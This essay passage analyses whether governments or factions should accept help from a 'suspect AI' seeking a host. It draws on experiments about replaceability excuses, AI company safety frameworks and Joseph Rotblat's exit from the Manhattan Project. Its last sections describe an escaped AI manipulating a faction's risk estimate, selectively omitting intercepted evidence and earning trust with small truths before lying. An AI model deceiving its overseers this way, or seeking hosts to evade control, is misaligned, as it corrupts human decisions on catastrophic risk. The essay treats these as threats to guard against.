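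The result was the same when the researchers filled the market with people of near-average scruples, which suggests it didn't depend on a few unusually selfish traders doing most of the business. Participants also traded more when the researchers led them to believe that others were trading more.

Participants considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all three markets. They hadn't persuaded themselves that the trades were acceptable. They made them anyway.

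The evidence on whether social norms discourage people from using the excuse is mixed. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) found that people didn't use the excuse "someone else will" when a clear social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to use it when no such norm existed. Yet the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study broke a norm they recognised. Perhaps people become less likely to follow a norm when they repeatedly see others ignore it. If so, a norm against hosting a suspect AI would be most useful before the first government breaks it.

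In a 2022 draft of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues also reported that people who had traded in the less restricted markets became too pessimistic about the others' morals. They saw a lot of selfish trading and underestimated how much of it came from people using the same excuse they had used. A government that watches its rivals race ahead could likewise mistake their fear of being left behind for indifference to the danger.

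Some people also seem to want an excuse. The same draft cites an experiment by Falk and Szech in which almost a third of participants paid to be less clearly responsible for a morally questionable outcome. A government can do something similar for free by not asking its spies whether the enemy would take the AI.

These experiments don't show how a cabinet would decide. The participants were mostly students risking a few euros, the harm was certain, and they knew exactly how others could replace them. A government has to guess whether anyone else would accept if it refused. It might also accept in order to save its citizens, which is a much better reason than earning €10. Generals, legislators and allies can challenge its estimate of whether it would be replaced, but its leaders can classify that estimate and choose who sees it. Still, the experiments do show that ordinary people act differently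 when they feel replaceable, even while they think the act is wrong, and it would be rash to assume that ministers don't.

### What AI companies have put in writing

Governments haven't published rules for accepting help from a suspect AI, but AI companies have published rules for responding to less careful competitors. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

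Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, found similar reasoning, stated or implied, in the policies of at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Several of these companies had moved towards allowing themselves looser restrictions in response to rivals. In 2023, Anthropic allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Google DeepMind moved partly the other way in September 2025, when it deleted a line that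 made its adoption of safety protocols depend on what others did, but it kept a narrower clause about security.

Meta's February 2025 framework takes the idea furthest. Under it, a model counts as critically dangerous only if a particular disaster wouldn't happen without that model. If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would count, for the same reason that neither of Parfit's gunmen made their victim worse off.

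The companies defend themselves with the same argument a faction would use. If a rival has already released something just as dangerous with weaker protections, a company that keeps its own expensive protections makes the world hardly any safer and may lose customers to the rival. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but doubt that companies can tell when it applies. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well it is safeguarded. In 2025, Anthropic wasn't even sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stronger protections. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and a company under competitive pressure has reason to overrate its own safeguards.

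Williams and colleagues argue that even with perfect information, a second dangerous model can add risk, as a second host can, and that two escaped models might help each other.

They also describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to give him cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the other four would have given him cancer anyway. Courts in some countries would hold every owner liable, because otherwise he could not recover damages from any of them.

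In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous AI development. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued without them, the least careful would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

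Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views. He expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Critics don't think that settles the matter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a question of trust, since one of the commitments Anthropic abandoned was not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also noticed that Anthropic used to start with strong protections and need a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will add more if its competitors do or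 if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the new policy at first, but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused under the old policy and would have used its escape clause instead. That would have given it a reason to claim that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. An open admission that the company may proceed despite a high risk is better. Similarly, a faction that says "this is dangerous and we are doing it anyway" is easier to hold to account than one that says its choice makes no difference.

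The new policy does have some checks. It leaves the company free to pause even when it doesn't have to, which Anthropic stated more clearly in April 2026, and in August the company paused some of its riskier training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, requires the company to explain itself if it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small. It must compare its models with its competitors', describe how the comparison affected the decision, and report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve the decision.

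OpenAI's clause may also change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its agents' break-in.

These are peacetime rules for companies building different models, and their critics can read them. A faction at war would probably decide in secret whether to accept help from a single AI that might serve both sides, so the same reasoning would meet much less resistance.

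### How small steps add up

In ratcheting, each actor measures itself against the other's latest step, so every step can look small while the total risk keeps growing. Williams and colleagues describe a similar "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be small and nobody notices the total.

Suppose North and South, two factions at war, both host the AI and take turns giving it more authority. North lets it plan supply routes, South lets it choose targets, North lets it fire without approval, and so on. Each step raises the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and each side has promised never to take a step that adds more than three. After ten steps the risk has risen by 20 points and neither side has broken its promise. If they had instead promised never to let the risk rise more than 10 points above its level before either accepted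 the AI's help, they would have had to stop after five steps.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's would protect against this if everyone judged their own safeguards correctly. Suppose instead that two companies each overrate their own safeguards by five points on a 100-point scale. One company is at 80. The other drops to 76, believes it is at 81, and concludes that it is still the safer of the two. The first then drops to 72, believing it is at 77. After ten such moves the lower score is 40, though both companies think they have followed the rule throughout.

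An actor's own earlier choices can also become part of the baseline. Suppose a faction accepts low-stakes help from the AI in March. Its enemy finds out and, in response, accepts help in April. In May the faction considers giving the AI more access, and its analysts correctly report that the enemy already hosts the AI and that holding back would achieve little. They don't mention that the faction helped create this situation. The faction still has to base its decision on the facts in May, but the analysts should also ask what the enemy will do in June if the faction goes further.

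So a faction needs two comparisons. The counterfactual baseline, which is what would happen if it refused now, shows how much its next step matters. A fixed starting point, such as the risk before anyone hosted the AI, shows how much the risk has grown. Anthropic has promised something similar, which is to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if the company's own contribution is limited.

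### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

A faction may also keep acting on a baseline that is no longer true. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, at Los Alamos in early 1944. He disliked the idea of such a weapon, but he feared that Germany would build one and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it, as he explained in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Unlike Williams's George, he took the weapons job because he expected somebody worse to build the bomb.

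Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. His reason for working on the Manhattan Project was gone, so he asked to leave, and he was on his way back to Britain before the end of the year. People often describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience.

Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work as predicted. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to leave the use of their work to others.

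Many of them may not have known as early as he did that there was no German bomb, but they all knew that Germany was beaten in May 1945. Scientists who had joined to beat Hitler to the bomb kept working on it after that reason was gone, and the first test came in July.

That doesn't mean they were wrong to stay. A faction can have a good new reason for an old decision, and ending the war with Japan was a serious one. But the faction should state the new reason and weigh it afresh. By 1945, the project had thousands of workers, an enormous budget and a nearly finished product, which made stopping harder whatever the Germans were doing. A faction that enlists an AI because it expects its enemy to would face similar pressures if the enemy turned out never to have wanted it, since the AI might already be running the faction's air defences.

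Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb, and it couldn't persuade anyone because the authorities didn't let him tell his colleagues why he was leaving. But it freed him to campaign against nuclear weapons, work for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### When the AI supplies the estimate

The AI that wants the faction to host it may also be the faction's main source on what happens if the faction refuses. It knows which other parties it has approached and how they replied. It can say that the enemy is about to accept, that the enemy would take no precautions, and that the AI will succeed even without a host. Each claim makes refusal look less useful, so the AI has a reason to make all of them whether or not they are true. Agent-4's fictional message to governments was also meant to make refusal look less useful.

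Suppose a faction thinks there is a 50% chance that its enemy would enlist the AI after a refusal, and the AI then says that the enemy certainly would. If the AI would always say this when it was true, and 90% of the time when it was false, the faction should raise its estimate only to about 53%. With the 20% and 2% risks from before, refusing still lowers the risk by about 8.5 percentage points. But if the faction trusted the AI like a good spy who is right 95% of the time, it would raise its estimate to 95%, and refusing would seem to lower the risk by only 0.9 points.

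The faction may find it hard to discount the AI's word that heavily, because AI systems have become very good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from AISI and Oxford by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An official with an intelligence staff is harder to mislead than a member of the public deciding whether to give to charity, but the official is also frightened, short of time and hoping to hear that accepting is safe.

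Companies disagree about how to handle this danger. In its 2025 update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, saying other policies would address the risk. Mowshowitz found the decision unconvincing. In thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he quoted the framework's original top threshold for persuasion, which described a model able to make almost anyone act on a belief against their natural interest. A suspect AI that persuasive could succeed even if its host's analysts made no mistakes of their own.

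The AI can also influence the estimate indirectly if analysts use it, or a close relative of it, to summarise intercepted messages, because it can choose what to leave out. Anthropic's current recommendations for the industry cover a similar risk. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be good at deception, the company wants developers to consider carefully whether the AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

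A faction can use the AI's claims that are easy to check, such as the address of a server on which a copy is running or a flaw in the enemy's network. But many accurate claims of this kind don't establish that the AI is honest about the enemy's intentions, because an AI planning to lie about something important would have good reason to tell the truth about smaller things first.

### Testing the argument

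The same baseline argument can be sound or an excuse, so the faction has to look at how it reached its conclusion. The most useful precaution is to estimate *s*, *b* and *u* before any offer arrives, when nobody knows which answer will be convenient. By the time an offer comes, the estimates will be partly out of date, and the offer itself is new evidence, so analysts should revise them and record the reason for each change. A new satellite photograph of the enemy's data centre is a good reason to raise *s*, but a bad week at the front is one only if the analysts can explain how it makes the enemy more likely to accept.

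People who don't gain from accepting should also make an estimate. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers are a reasonable model. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it.

In a war this is harder, because everyone in a threatened country gains from winning. Officials from a neutral state have no defeat to fear, so they might be biased the other way. The faction could ask both and compare their estimates. If its own staff put *s* at 95% and the neutrals put it at 40%, the faction learns that its certainty doesn't come from the evidence alone.

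The estimate should name the alternative hosts. "Someone will take it" is almost impossible to refute, but spies can investigate a claim like "the enemy's northern command will run it at this data centre within a month". For each candidate, the analysts should say how it would get past every obstacle to enlisting the AI. They should also say what the candidate would do if the faction accepted the AI's help, because an enemy that would enlist the AI either way isn't a substitute for the faction.

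Before accepting, the leaders should write down a finding that would make them refuse, or cut the AI off later. For example, they might agree to stop if they learned that the enemy had turned the AI down, or that its copies could run only on the faction's own computers. Joseph Rotblat could have named such a finding in 1944, when he left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Leaders who can't think of any such finding aren't basing their decision on what would happen if they refused.

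Anthropic's current policy partly passes this test. The company has committed that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's 2025 clause sets four conditions for lowering the company's safeguards, but none covers when it would raise them again if the competitor improved.

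A faction also needs a set date to review its decision to accept the AI's help, because the people running the AI will rarely volunteer that the original reason no longer applies. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, which would be far too slow in a war. The faction might review its decision every week, and immediately after any sign that the enemy has refused the AI's help or that the AI has lied.

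The review has to happen while the faction can still act on it, and removing an AI can take months, as it did when the Pentagon dropped Claude. A faction should therefore find out how long removal would take, ideally by rehearsing it, before using the AI in any system it has to keep running.
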